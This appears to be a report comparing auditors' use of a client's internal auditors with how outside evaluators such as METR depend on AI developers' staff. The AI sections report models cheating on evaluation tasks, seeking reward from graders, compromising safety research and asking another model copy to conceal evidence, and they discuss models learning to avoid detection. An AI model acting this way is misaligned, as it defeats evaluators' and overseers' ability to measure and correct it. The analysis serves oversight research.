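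AUASB's *Basis for Conclusions ASSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) gives two reasons for the decision: consistency with ASA 610 and the ethics code, and the support of most respondents. It adds that the code already prohibited direct assistance in sustainability assurance, and that the AUASB did not expect the APESB to change its position. Four months earlier, the AUASB had written that the APESB had yet to consider the question for sustainability assurance. Both statements could be true if the existing prohibition was broad enough to cover sustainability assurance, but then the code was not evidence that anyone had reconsidered the issue for this work.

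The institute had called this reasoning self-perpetuating, since the AUASB was using its own earlier ban to justify another. That is a fair criticism of the argument from principle, but consistency has a practical value in Australia that it lacks in the UK, because Australian law requires a company's financial auditor to also check its climate report. For example, a trucking company's fuel invoices may support both the fuel expense in its accounts and the emissions figure in its climate report. Without the new ban, an internal auditor could have checked an invoice for the emissions figure but not for the fuel expense.

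The ban applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2025. As in the UK, assurance providers can still use internal audit's own work, and the AUASB promised to develop detailed guidance on this with the institute. CA ANZ and CPA Australia had asked for guidance on overseas service centres, nine years after the AUASB's bulletin on them. The consultation paper also included a question on whether the AUASB should reconsider the ban on direct assistance in financial audits. The institute and the two professional bodies said yes, but the AUASB did not address the question in its published reasons.

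## Countries that permit it: the United States, South Africa and India

American external auditors had written rules on direct assistance long before the IAASB finalized its own. The PCAOB's *AU Section 322*, which covered audits of periods ending after 15 December 1991, explained how to use a company's internal auditors for direct assistance. Its successor is still in force and forbids less than ISA 610 does. South Africa and India adopted the international standard, although South Africa's regulator initially decided on a ban before reversing that decision. Most of the research on how direct assistance affects audits also comes from the United States.

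### The rule for American public companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its main rules on direct assistance are in one paragraph of a standard called AS 2605, which is included in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the collected text for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

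If Tarn Supplies were listed in New York, Marsh could still use Craig and Dunn to check the ageing report. She would have to assess their competence and objectivity, explain their responsibilities and the purpose of the test, and tell them to bring her every significant accounting or auditing issue. She would also have to supervise, review, evaluate and test their work as much as the circumstances required.

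AS 2605 reserves some judgments for the external auditor, such as how high the risks are, whether the auditors have done enough testing, and whether a significant estimate is reasonable. For other work, Marsh has to do more of the testing herself as the amounts grow and as either the risk of error or the subjectivity of the evidence rises. The standard lists additions to fixed assets as an example of low risk. Dunn could check that the delivery vans Tarn bought this year exist, and Marsh might only need to test some of his work. She could never rely on internal auditors' tests alone for the bad-debt provision.

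Internal auditors also may not do anything that another PCAOB standard reserves for the external auditor. AS 2605 cites the PCAOB's new confirmation standard as an example, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Under that standard, when Marsh writes to customers to ask what they owe, she must choose the customers, send the letters and receive the replies herself.

AS 2605 lacks several of ISA 610's safeguards. Marsh would not need written promises from Tarn or from Craig and Dunn, and she would not have to agree with the audit committee that her use of them was not excessive. (A separate PCAOB standard covers communication with audit committees.) She could ask Craig to retest the credit limits he tested in June, which ISA 610 forbids, but she would have to consider his earlier involvement when she assessed his objectivity.

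### How the PCAOB treats independence

The PCAOB permits direct assistance even though it takes a strict view of independence. Under its general standard, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge objectively and impartially. The PCAOB also accepts that internal auditors are not independent of the company.

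The PCAOB starts from much the same facts as the FRC but permits direct assistance, which the FRC prohibits. Its standards apply the independence test to the external auditor, who alone is responsible for the opinion, and require the auditor to check the internal auditors' work.

The PCAOB exists to protect investors, so its acceptance of direct assistance is some evidence against the FRC's view that the practice conflicts with shareholders' expectations. The evidence is weak because the PCAOB inherited most of AS 2605 from the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose copyright notice is still at the end of the standard. The rules that the PCAOB adopted in 2007 for audits of internal control are better evidence of its own view.

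### Help from employees outside internal audit

At many American public companies, the external auditor also gives an opinion on whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which governs this work, lets the auditor receive direct assistance from internal auditors, from other employees, and from third parties working under the direction of management or the audit committee.

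Suppose Marsh wants to test whether Tarn's credit controllers reviewed the ageing report every month. Under ISA 610 she could give that test only to internal auditors, but under AS 2201 she could also consider using an accountant from payroll. ACCA suggested a similar extension to IESBA in 2012, and IESBA refused because employees outside internal audit lack the internal audit function's systematic approach and quality control.

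AS 2201 instead requires the external auditor to assess each helper's competence and objectivity. The auditor can make greater use of people who are more competent and objective, and should not use anyone who is low on either measure. A credit controller testing his own monthly review would presumably fail this assessment. The payroll accountant has no stake in that review, but she may report to the finance director, who has a stake in the result. The PCAOB normally expects internal auditors and others whose main job is testing or compliance to be more competent and objective. The external auditor must also do more of the work personally when the control carries more risk.

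The payroll accountant's test could affect the audit of the accounts too. If it shows that the monthly review works, Marsh may use it to justify lowering her assessment of the risk that Tarn's controls will miss an error. She could then do less testing of the receivables themselves.

In a policy statement on an earlier version of the standard, PCAOB (2005) urged auditors to take advantage of their "significant flexibility" to use the work of others. Its inspectors later reviewed the first year of audits under the 2007 standard, then called Auditing Standard No. 5. According to IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5*, the review was generally positive but found some fault with how external auditors used others to test controls. This is useful evidence because the inspectors examined real audits, but "others" covers both borrowed staff and work that the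 company had already done.

These rules on direct assistance remain current in December 2026. An amended AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December, but the amendments change only a paragraph on planning and add one at the end. AS 2201 still refers auditors to AS 2605.

### Private companies

The AICPA writes the standards for audits of American companies that are not public. Its rules on internal auditors are in SAS 128, part of its *Statements on Auditing Standards* (2014), and the document was still on its website in 2023 (AICPA, 2023). SAS 128 applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2014, the same date as the IAASB's rules on direct assistance. The AICPA based SAS 128 on ISA 610 but loosened several requirements.

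Under SAS 128, the company must acknowledge in writing that its internal auditors may follow the external auditor's instructions and that it will not intervene in their work. A written promise from the internal auditors is optional. The external auditor must tell the board or audit committee how she plans to use direct assistance, but they do not have to agree that the amount is not excessive. She must decide whether she is sufficiently involved in the audit, and the guidance does not expect her to base that decision on a percentage of hours.

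SAS 128 also replaces ISA 610's list of forbidden work with factors for the external auditor to weigh. Its guidance gives questioning people about fraud risks and choosing unpredictable tests as two examples of unsuitable tasks. For the most serious risks, the guidance would confine internal auditors to procedures that involve limited judgment. According to O'Reilly's *AU-C 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, the AICPA excluded internal auditors from its definition of the audit team, as IESBA had done.

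| | ISA 610 | PCAOB standards | SAS 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may help | Internal auditors | Internal auditors, and in audits of internal control also other employees and some third parties | Internal auditors |
| Work in higher-risk areas | Forbidden if it needs more than limited judgment | Allowed, but the external auditor must also test directly | Guidance advises limited judgment only for significant risks |
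| Retesting what internal audit has reported on | Forbidden | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Written promise from the company | Required | Not required | Required |
| Written promise from the internal auditors | Required | Not required | Optional |

The company's promise has spread beyond private companies. Morgan Lewis' *Financial Reporting and the Law* (2014), a law firm's note to clients, warned public companies that their contracts with external auditors might include the promise, even though no PCAOB standard requires it. The firm accepted that auditors might need the promise to rely comfortably on a company's staff, and that direct assistance might lower the cost of the audit. But it advised companies to consider whether a duty not to "intervene" could interfere with ordinary employment decisions.

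For example, Tarn might want to move Craig to its finance department in January, halfway through the ageing check. The transfer would be routine for Tarn, but Marsh would lose a trained helper and might wonder whether the finance director had wanted him off the audit. It is unclear from the wording of the promise whether Tarn may transfer him.

### Fees and delays

Experiments and surveys suggested that internal auditors could make external audits cheaper. But studies of actual fees generally found no relationship between internal auditors' contribution and fees, or found that companies whose internal auditors appeared to contribute more paid higher fees.

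Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, thought the earlier fee studies had measured internal audit's contribution badly. They obtained unpublished data from the Institute of Internal Auditors and built new measures based on the American auditing standard of the time. They then looked at unexpected fees, the part of a fee that a company's size, complexity and similar features do not explain. If those features predict a fee of $2 million and the company pays $1.8 million, its unexpected fee is minus $200,000.

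Companies whose internal auditors contributed more had lower unexpected fees. The reductions were associated with direct assistance, not with reliance on work the internal auditors had already done. One plausible reason is that an hour of Craig's time on the ageing check replaces most of an hour that Marsh's firm would have charged for. If Marsh relies on his June test instead, she has to evaluate how he planned it, repeat some of it and decide whether it answers her question.

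*Audit Fee Reductions from Internal Audit-Provided Assistance* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2012) suggests that external auditors give internal auditors more valuable tasks, not just more tasks, when the audit committee oversees internal audit more closely or the company spends more on it. Help from outsourced internal auditors had a cost advantage, but this shrank as companies improved their own internal audit departments.

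Abbott, Parker and Peters (2012) also found, in *Internal Audit Assistance and External Audit Timeliness*, that audits with more help from internal auditors finished with less delay. The strength of the link depended on, among other things, how well internal and external auditors coordinated and how much the company invested in the quality of internal audit. Both of their studies deal with internal audit assistance in general, so they separate direct assistance from other help less clearly than Prawitt and colleagues do.

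By contrast, a later study from France, *Some evidence on the impact of internal audit on external audit fees*, links internal audit's contribution to higher fees. It combines the quality of internal audit with the help it gives, so it does not directly contradict the American finding about direct assistance.

### Why the fee studies do not settle the matter

None of these studies assigned direct assistance to companies at random. A company that lends capable internal auditors probably differs from other companies in ways that also affect its audit fee.

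Suppose the company that paid $200,000 less than predicted keeps unusually tidy records, which alone saved its external auditor $150,000 of work. Direct assistance would then have saved only $50,000, but a simple comparison would put the saving at $200,000. This is a realistic worry because external auditors might well charge less to companies with better internal audit, whoever does the testing. Ege (2014) found less management misconduct at such companies, even after allowing for the quality of their boards, audit committees and external auditors.

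The bias could also run in the other direction, because a company that cares about its accounts may pay for both good internal auditors and a more thorough external audit. Alzeban and Sawan (2016) gathered data from 229 chief internal auditors at companies listed in London and found that companies paid higher audit fees when their internal audit followed its professional standards more closely.

Prawitt and colleagues' comparison partly addresses this objection. If good internal audit lowered fees by itself, companies whose external auditors relied on internal audit's earlier work should also have paid less, and they did not. But the comparison does not rule out hard bargaining as an explanation. A finance director who insists on a lower fee may offer staff as part of the deal, and some of the reduction would then come from the negotiation rather than from the hours those employees saved.

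The bans in the United Kingdom and Australia could provide a better test. Researchers could compare changes in fees and accounting errors at companies that used direct assistance until 2014 with changes at similar companies that had never used it. They would need records of which companies had used it, and the regulators did not have them.

### Whether the audits are any good

A cheaper or faster audit may also be lower in quality. Bame-Aldred and colleagues (2013) reviewed the research on external auditors' reliance on internal audit and found "a paucity of research" on how this reliance affects audit quality.

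Some experiments bear on whether internal auditors favour their employer. Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012) compared how internal and external auditors evaluated weaknesses in a company's controls. The internal auditors identified with the company more strongly, as opponents of direct assistance would expect. But there was some evidence that they were less lenient than the external auditors, meaning that they supported management's preferred position less. Identifying more strongly with the company was associated with more leniency among external auditors but less among internal auditors.

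This is the best evidence against assuming that loyalty to a company makes its internal auditors lenient. An internal auditor who cares about the company may want it to fix its weaknesses. But the experiment was about internal controls, where the company often benefits from learning about problems. If Craig finds that Tarn has understated its bad debts, the immediate result is lower profit and perhaps an angry lender. He might be strict about a missing approval but still hesitate to report the understated debts.

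Burt (2016) found another possible advantage. In his experiment, employees identified more with an internal auditor than with an external one, and were therefore willing to share more about weaknesses in the company's controls. The difference was larger when the weakness was more severe. A warehouse worker might tell Dunn something he would not tell Marsh. But he might be less open if he knew that Dunn was working for Marsh that week, and if Dunn did not mention it, the worker could reasonably feel deceived.

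External auditors seem to notice some threats to internal auditors' objectivity. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) studied companies that use internal audit as a training ground for managers. More than half of companies with an internal audit function either hire people for that purpose or rotate existing employees through the department before promoting them. Those companies paid higher external audit fees, and in an experiment external auditors considered their internal auditors less objective but no less competent. AS 2605 partly addresses this problem by directing external auditors to ask whether company policy stops internal auditors from auditing departments they are due to join.

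Pay has a similar effect. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2016) found higher external audit fees where internal auditors' pay depended on the company's performance, especially when it came as shares or share options rather than cash bonuses. Marsh decided that Craig's profit bonus was too small to matter, but the higher fees suggest that external auditors often do take such bonuses into account, despite the exception for ordinary pay in ISA 610's guidance.

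Other experiments raise doubts about how external auditors behave under the arrangement. In one from 1999, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, audit managers planned fewer hours because they could rely on internal auditors, even though the quality of the internal auditors' work was questionable. They did so even when the client had not asked for a lower fee. When a client did press for one, the stated preferences of the managers' own partners did not offset the pressure. This supports the European regulators' worry about fees and suggests that competition between audit firms could lead managers to cut hours in this way without any demand from the client.

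Pike, Chui and colleagues (2016) tested 107 experienced auditors and found that those who had helped develop internal audit's plan trusted internal audit more. They proposed smaller audit budgets and repeated less of its work, and they continued to rely on it more heavily after discovering a problem that effective controls should have prevented. The experiment did not involve direct assistance, but in direct assistance the external auditor designs the test herself, so she may be even more inclined to trust the result. If so, her control over the work, which makes direct assistance look safer than other uses of internal audit, could also weaken her recheck of it.

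Silva, Inácio and Vieira asked external auditors directly about audit quality and received 131 answers from Portugal and 149 from Spain. The Spanish auditors thought using internal audit improved the quality of the external audit and reduced the planned hours, but not the fee. The Portuguese auditors did not think the effect was large enough to change quality, testing or fees. These are auditors' opinions about internal audit's work in general, and they do not show whether the audits caught more errors.

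The participants in all these experiments and surveys were auditors or company employees. None of the researchers asked investors or lenders whether they would trust an audit less if they knew that the company's own staff had done some of the testing. That was the main question for the FRC and the AUASB. Researchers could address it with a fairly simple experiment, giving investors the same accounts and audit opinion, telling only half of them about the direct assistance, and comparing each group's confidence in the figures.

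### South Africa's reversal

South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) came close to joining the countries that ban direct assistance. In a May 2013 notice, *IAASB Releases ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, IRBA told auditors that its standards committee would consider the new text in June. In February 2014, the board decided to prohibit direct assistance.

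The committee then asked for wider consultation to find out how often and how extensively auditors used direct assistance. After hearing the results, the board reconsidered on 27 May and decided to permit it. IRBA announced the change on 3 July without giving any figures on use or explaining which findings had changed the board's mind.

Like IRBA, the FRC asked about the use of direct assistance after deciding to ban it, but the FRC's consultation was about when the ban should start. IRBA was willing to reopen the decision itself. A ban would have been disruptive if many South African auditors used direct assistance, but widespread use does not show that a practice is safe, and it means that any harm would affect more audits.

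IRBA also considered two rules in its own code of conduct. The first was IESBA's new definition of the engagement team, which IRBA had adopted in a revised code published in March 2014, while the ban was still in force. The second prohibits an audit firm from providing both internal and external audit services to the same client. This addresses one of the problems the German institute of auditors had raised, because a South African firm cannot supply a client's internal auditors and then use them on its external audit.

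IRBA permitted direct assistance without setting extra limits. It reminded external auditors to pay attention to ISA 610's extensive requirements and guidance, and stressed that the partner in charge remains fully responsible for the audit. It also warned that its inspectors would check compliance when they examined audit files.

Inspection makes the paperwork ISA 610 requires more useful, because a firm has more reason to do the work properly if it expects an inspector to read its file. But the inspector would read the file after investors had already relied on the audit opinion.

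IRBA's decision also departs from the pattern in IESBA's 2012 consultation, where the audit regulators that replied were much less enthusiastic about direct assistance than the audit firms were. IRBA and the PCAOB both inspect audits and permit direct assistance, so regulators that inspect audits evidently do not all reach the same conclusion as the eleven European regulators.

IRBA advised auditors to consider clients that operate in countries where direct assistance may be illegal. A similar issue arises when a British group owns a South African company, because the UK ban also covers work for the group audit.

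### India's adoption

India followed the international text closely. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI) issued its version, *Standard on Auditing (SA) 610(Revised), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2016), in February 2016, for periods beginning on or after 1 April that year. The previous Indian standard, from 2009, had excluded direct assistance from its scope, as the old international standard did. ICAI's *Implementation Guide to Standard on Auditing (SA) 610(Revised)* (2018) describes the inclusion of direct assistance as the most significant change. ICAI (2016) also kept the paragraph that allows the standard to be overridden by any law prohibiting the practice.

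### Where direct assistance is allowed

The table covers audits of financial statements. The entry for Germany comes from the AUASB's 2015 list of countries with a ban, not from a German source.

| Country | Direct assistance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| United States, public companies | Allowed | PCAOB, standards for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
| United States, private companies | Allowed | AICPA, February 2014 |
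| South Africa | Allowed | IRBA, decision of 27 May 2014 |
| India | Allowed | ICAI, February 2016 |
| New Zealand | Allowed | XRB, 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Prohibited | FRC, June 2013 |
| Australia | Prohibited | AUASB, October 2013 |
| Germany | Prohibited | AUASB, May 2015 |

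## How outside AI evaluators work with developers' staff today

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, let outside evaluators, either private organisations or government bodies, test some of these models before release. The findings often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Evaluators depend on the developer's staff for access, information and technical help. But the evaluators' reports and system cards from 2025 and 2026 contain no clear example of direct assistance, in which the developer's employees would run the evaluator's tests as the evaluator instructed.

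Most of the detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Other evaluators may work differently. METR usually states the terms of its access at the top of its reports.

### Five working arrangements

Evaluators and developers divide the work in five main ways, and one evaluation can combine several of them:

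- Public access: the evaluator tests the same product that any customer can use.
- Special access: the developer provides models or information that the public cannot get, and its staff answer questions.
- Borrowed staff: the developer's employees run the evaluator's tests on its instructions.
- Embedded evaluators: the evaluator's own employees work inside the developer.
- Joint research: researchers from both organisations carry out a study together.

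Only borrowing the developer's staff corresponds to direct assistance. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model will answer 200 dangerous questions about chemistry, but the developer won't let the model outside its network. One of the developer's engineers follows the evaluator's written instructions to ask the model the questions, then returns the complete records. The evaluator grades the answers and watches the engineer repeat some of the questions. The engineer is in much the same position as Craig at Tarn Supplies, because each is paid by the company under examination.

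If the engineer had asked the same questions a month earlier for the developer's own purposes, the evaluator could still read the results and decide how much to trust them. That would be closer to an external auditor using work the internal auditors had already done.

### Public access

An evaluator with public access needs no permission from the developer and can publish whatever it finds, but it may not know which model it has tested. Outside testers had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's safeguards stopped certain prompts from reaching the model, and in the company's apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task.

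Most evaluators used the API, which lets one program send requests to another. When a prompt was flagged, the API returned a refusal, and the evaluator could either count the task as a failure or send it to Opus 4.8.

How the evaluator handles blocked tasks affects the score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the safeguards block 10 of them, and Fable 5 solves 81 of the other 90. If the evaluator counts the blocked tasks as failures, the score is 81%. If Opus 4.8 solves six of the blocked tasks, the score is 87%, but it combines the results of two models. Neither figure shows what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards, and only Anthropic could switch them off.

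### Special access: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the finished model through an API, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool.

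METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR discarded the attempts with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Whoever grades the records can therefore change the result more than twentyfold without altering the records. METR did the grading itself and considered none of the figures robust.

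METR chose, ran and graded its own tests, but the results were inconclusive, so it relied partly on information from OpenAI. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text. The two organisations informally understood this to be a check for confidential information, and METR said that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same approval requirement for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

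A reader of such a report cannot easily repeat the grading. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. As an example of what full records make possible, NIST, the American standards agency, cites SWE-bench, a test of programming ability that publishes logs of the attempts on its leaderboard. When people discovered a loophole in the test, outsiders could use the logs to see how much it had affected the results. Where commercial secrecy rules out publishing logs, NIST suggests that evaluators at least publish how they set up the tests and how they looked for cheating.

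### Special access: Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

METR relied more on the developer when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. According to METR (2026), its main evidence was background information about AI trends and earlier models, and information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning.

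An evaluator can learn much less from a benchmark score than from a full record of the test. If a developer reports that its model solved 70% of a set of tasks, the evaluator cannot tell from that number how many successes involved cheating. METR could look for cheating in its own tests of Mythos 5.1, but for any benchmark where it had only a score, it would have had to trust that Anthropic had checked.

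METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. Three weeks later, METR accepted the same terms for Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public AI research contest (METR, 2026).

METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, because findings can be consistent with a claim without testing it, but a reader who saw only the card's summary might think that outsiders had checked the claim.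 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, so the external testing may not have been METR's alone.

Developers often publish outsiders' findings in their system cards, including unfavourable ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this in its system card, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers can also get the findings wrong or let them go out of date. Anthropic revised its card for Claude Mythos Preview because its account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, did not match the latest version of the group's report.

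### Reviews of a developer's own assessment

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. According to METR, Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR had received some of this evidence through other collaborations. Because Anthropic ran the tests and the survey itself, the nearest equivalent in auditing is again the use of internal audit's own work. METR can question the method and the reasoning, but it did not design the survey or decide whom to ask.

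Some of these reviews are brief. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

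### The missing case: borrowed staff

The closest example to direct assistance is METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, the review covered METR's recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on the models and OpenAI's follow-up. The experiments were part of OpenAI's Preparedness work on severe risks. METR influenced OpenAI's tests through recommendations, which OpenAI could decline, rather than instructions. For this to be direct assistance, OpenAI's staff would have to carry out METR's own experiments.

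Work with government evaluators can be hard to classify. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists biological "red teaming with the CAISI" among its evaluations. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and red teaming means trying to make a model do something harmful. The phrase could describe tests that CAISI ran alone or tests that its experts ran together with Anthropic's staff.

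One likely reason for the lack of examples is that evaluators can work through an API. Marsh needed somebody to sit in Tarn's offices and open 120 files, but METR can test an unreleased model from its own computers once the developer has given it access. The developer's engineers still have to keep the model running, but this resembles a credit controller fetching invoices. Their help becomes direct assistance only if they carry out part of the test.

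Direct assistance may also go unreported. If an evaluator's software failed on the eighth day of a ten-day evaluation and one of the developer's engineers reran the last 50 tasks, the published report might mention only that the evaluator had API access. ISA 610 would require an external auditor to record such help.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting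 firm Accenture as evaluators.

Anthropic gave the METR team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

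This is the reverse of direct assistance, because the METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices but are still METR's employees.

However, the two arrangements could easily be confused. Suppose one of the researchers wants to know how often Anthropic's engineers overrule the company's AI agents, and the records are in a database she has never used. She asks an engineer at the next desk for help. If he retrieves 500 records she has specified, he is only finding documents. If he also reads them and counts the cases in which someone overruled the agent, he is doing part of her assessment. They may not notice the difference, particularly if Anthropic has told him to treat her as a colleague.

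On 5 November METR published two results of its wider access to Anthropic. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check it.

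The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR depended on Anthropic for almost all its evidence but still disagreed with the company in public. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who did what

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, the Mythos 5.1 evaluation and the assessment of research at Anthropic divided the work as follows:

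| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests or evidence | METR, which also used scores OpenAI shared | METR chose a few tests; Anthropic supplied 212 benchmark scores | METR, drawing on extensive internal data from Anthropic |
| Who ran the tests | METR, through an API | METR ran its own, through an API | Much of the evidence was Anthropic's own |
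| Who saw the raw records | METR, including the model's raw reasoning | METR, for its own tests | METR saw non-public evidence that readers cannot see |
| Who graded or judged the results | METR | METR, for its own tests and the overall conclusion | METR |
| Who could change the report | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could edit it; METR signed off | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
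| Who paid | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors |

The last row leaves out in-kind support. METR is funded mainly by donations, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that AI companies provide.

The right to change a report has varied even between the same two organisations. In autumn 2026 Anthropic could edit METR's summaries for its system cards and veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but could only redact the November assessment. METR had different terms in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information,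 and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

### Joint research

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to study whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues start from the idea that a reward-seeking model will change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

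If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of computer code and starts writing in that style, it might be seeking reward, or it might assume that the user likes the style too. The researchers therefore trained the model further on documents written to make it believe that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another, then observed whose preference it followed. When they did this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, the later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

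An outsider with only public access could not have done this experiment, because it needed unfinished versions of o3 and a way to train them further. OpenAI's researchers were partners in the study, not staff lent to an outsider who would then give an independent opinion on their company. The result is therefore best treated as the work of both organisations. Independent evaluators could still use the same method on other models later if a developer gave them enough access.

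### Why evaluators need developers' staff

Before release, a model exists only on computers the developer controls, so the developer's staff decide when an evaluator can start and which version it gets. METR (2026) completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, using API access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It referred readers to its November assessment for a broader view of how far AI was automating research at Anthropic. That assessment covered the same version and drew on much more internal information.

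Security concerns also limit what a developer will share. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. But METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer worried about such attacks might prefer its own engineers to run an evaluator's tests inside its own network, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for borrowed staff.

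Specialised tools also make evaluators depend on developers. A model may perform much better with the developer's own software, which is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for Codex. An evaluator who sets the software up badly could underestimate the model's abilities. One of the developer's engineers who uses it every day would make fewer mistakes, but might also know which settings make the model look safe.

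The deadline of ten business days also leaves little time to repair a broken test or write a new one. METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with a minimal set of tasks, but could not find one even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Borrowed engineers could help run more tests in the time available, but they could not make up for a shortage of hard ones.

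Some questions are about the company more than the model, and outside testing cannot answer them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but warned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. METR thought an ordinary evaluation before release could not check this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

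## Would borrowed AI lab staff raise the same concerns?

Lawmakers and researchers have begun to write independence rules for outside evaluators of AI models. These rules deal mainly with money, ownership and control over conclusions, not with evaluators who borrow the developer's current employees. ISA 610 helps with that case because most of the worries about internal auditors also apply to borrowed engineers. But the engineers would not meet one of the standard's first requirements, which is that the borrowed staff be internal auditors.

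### The European Union's code of practice

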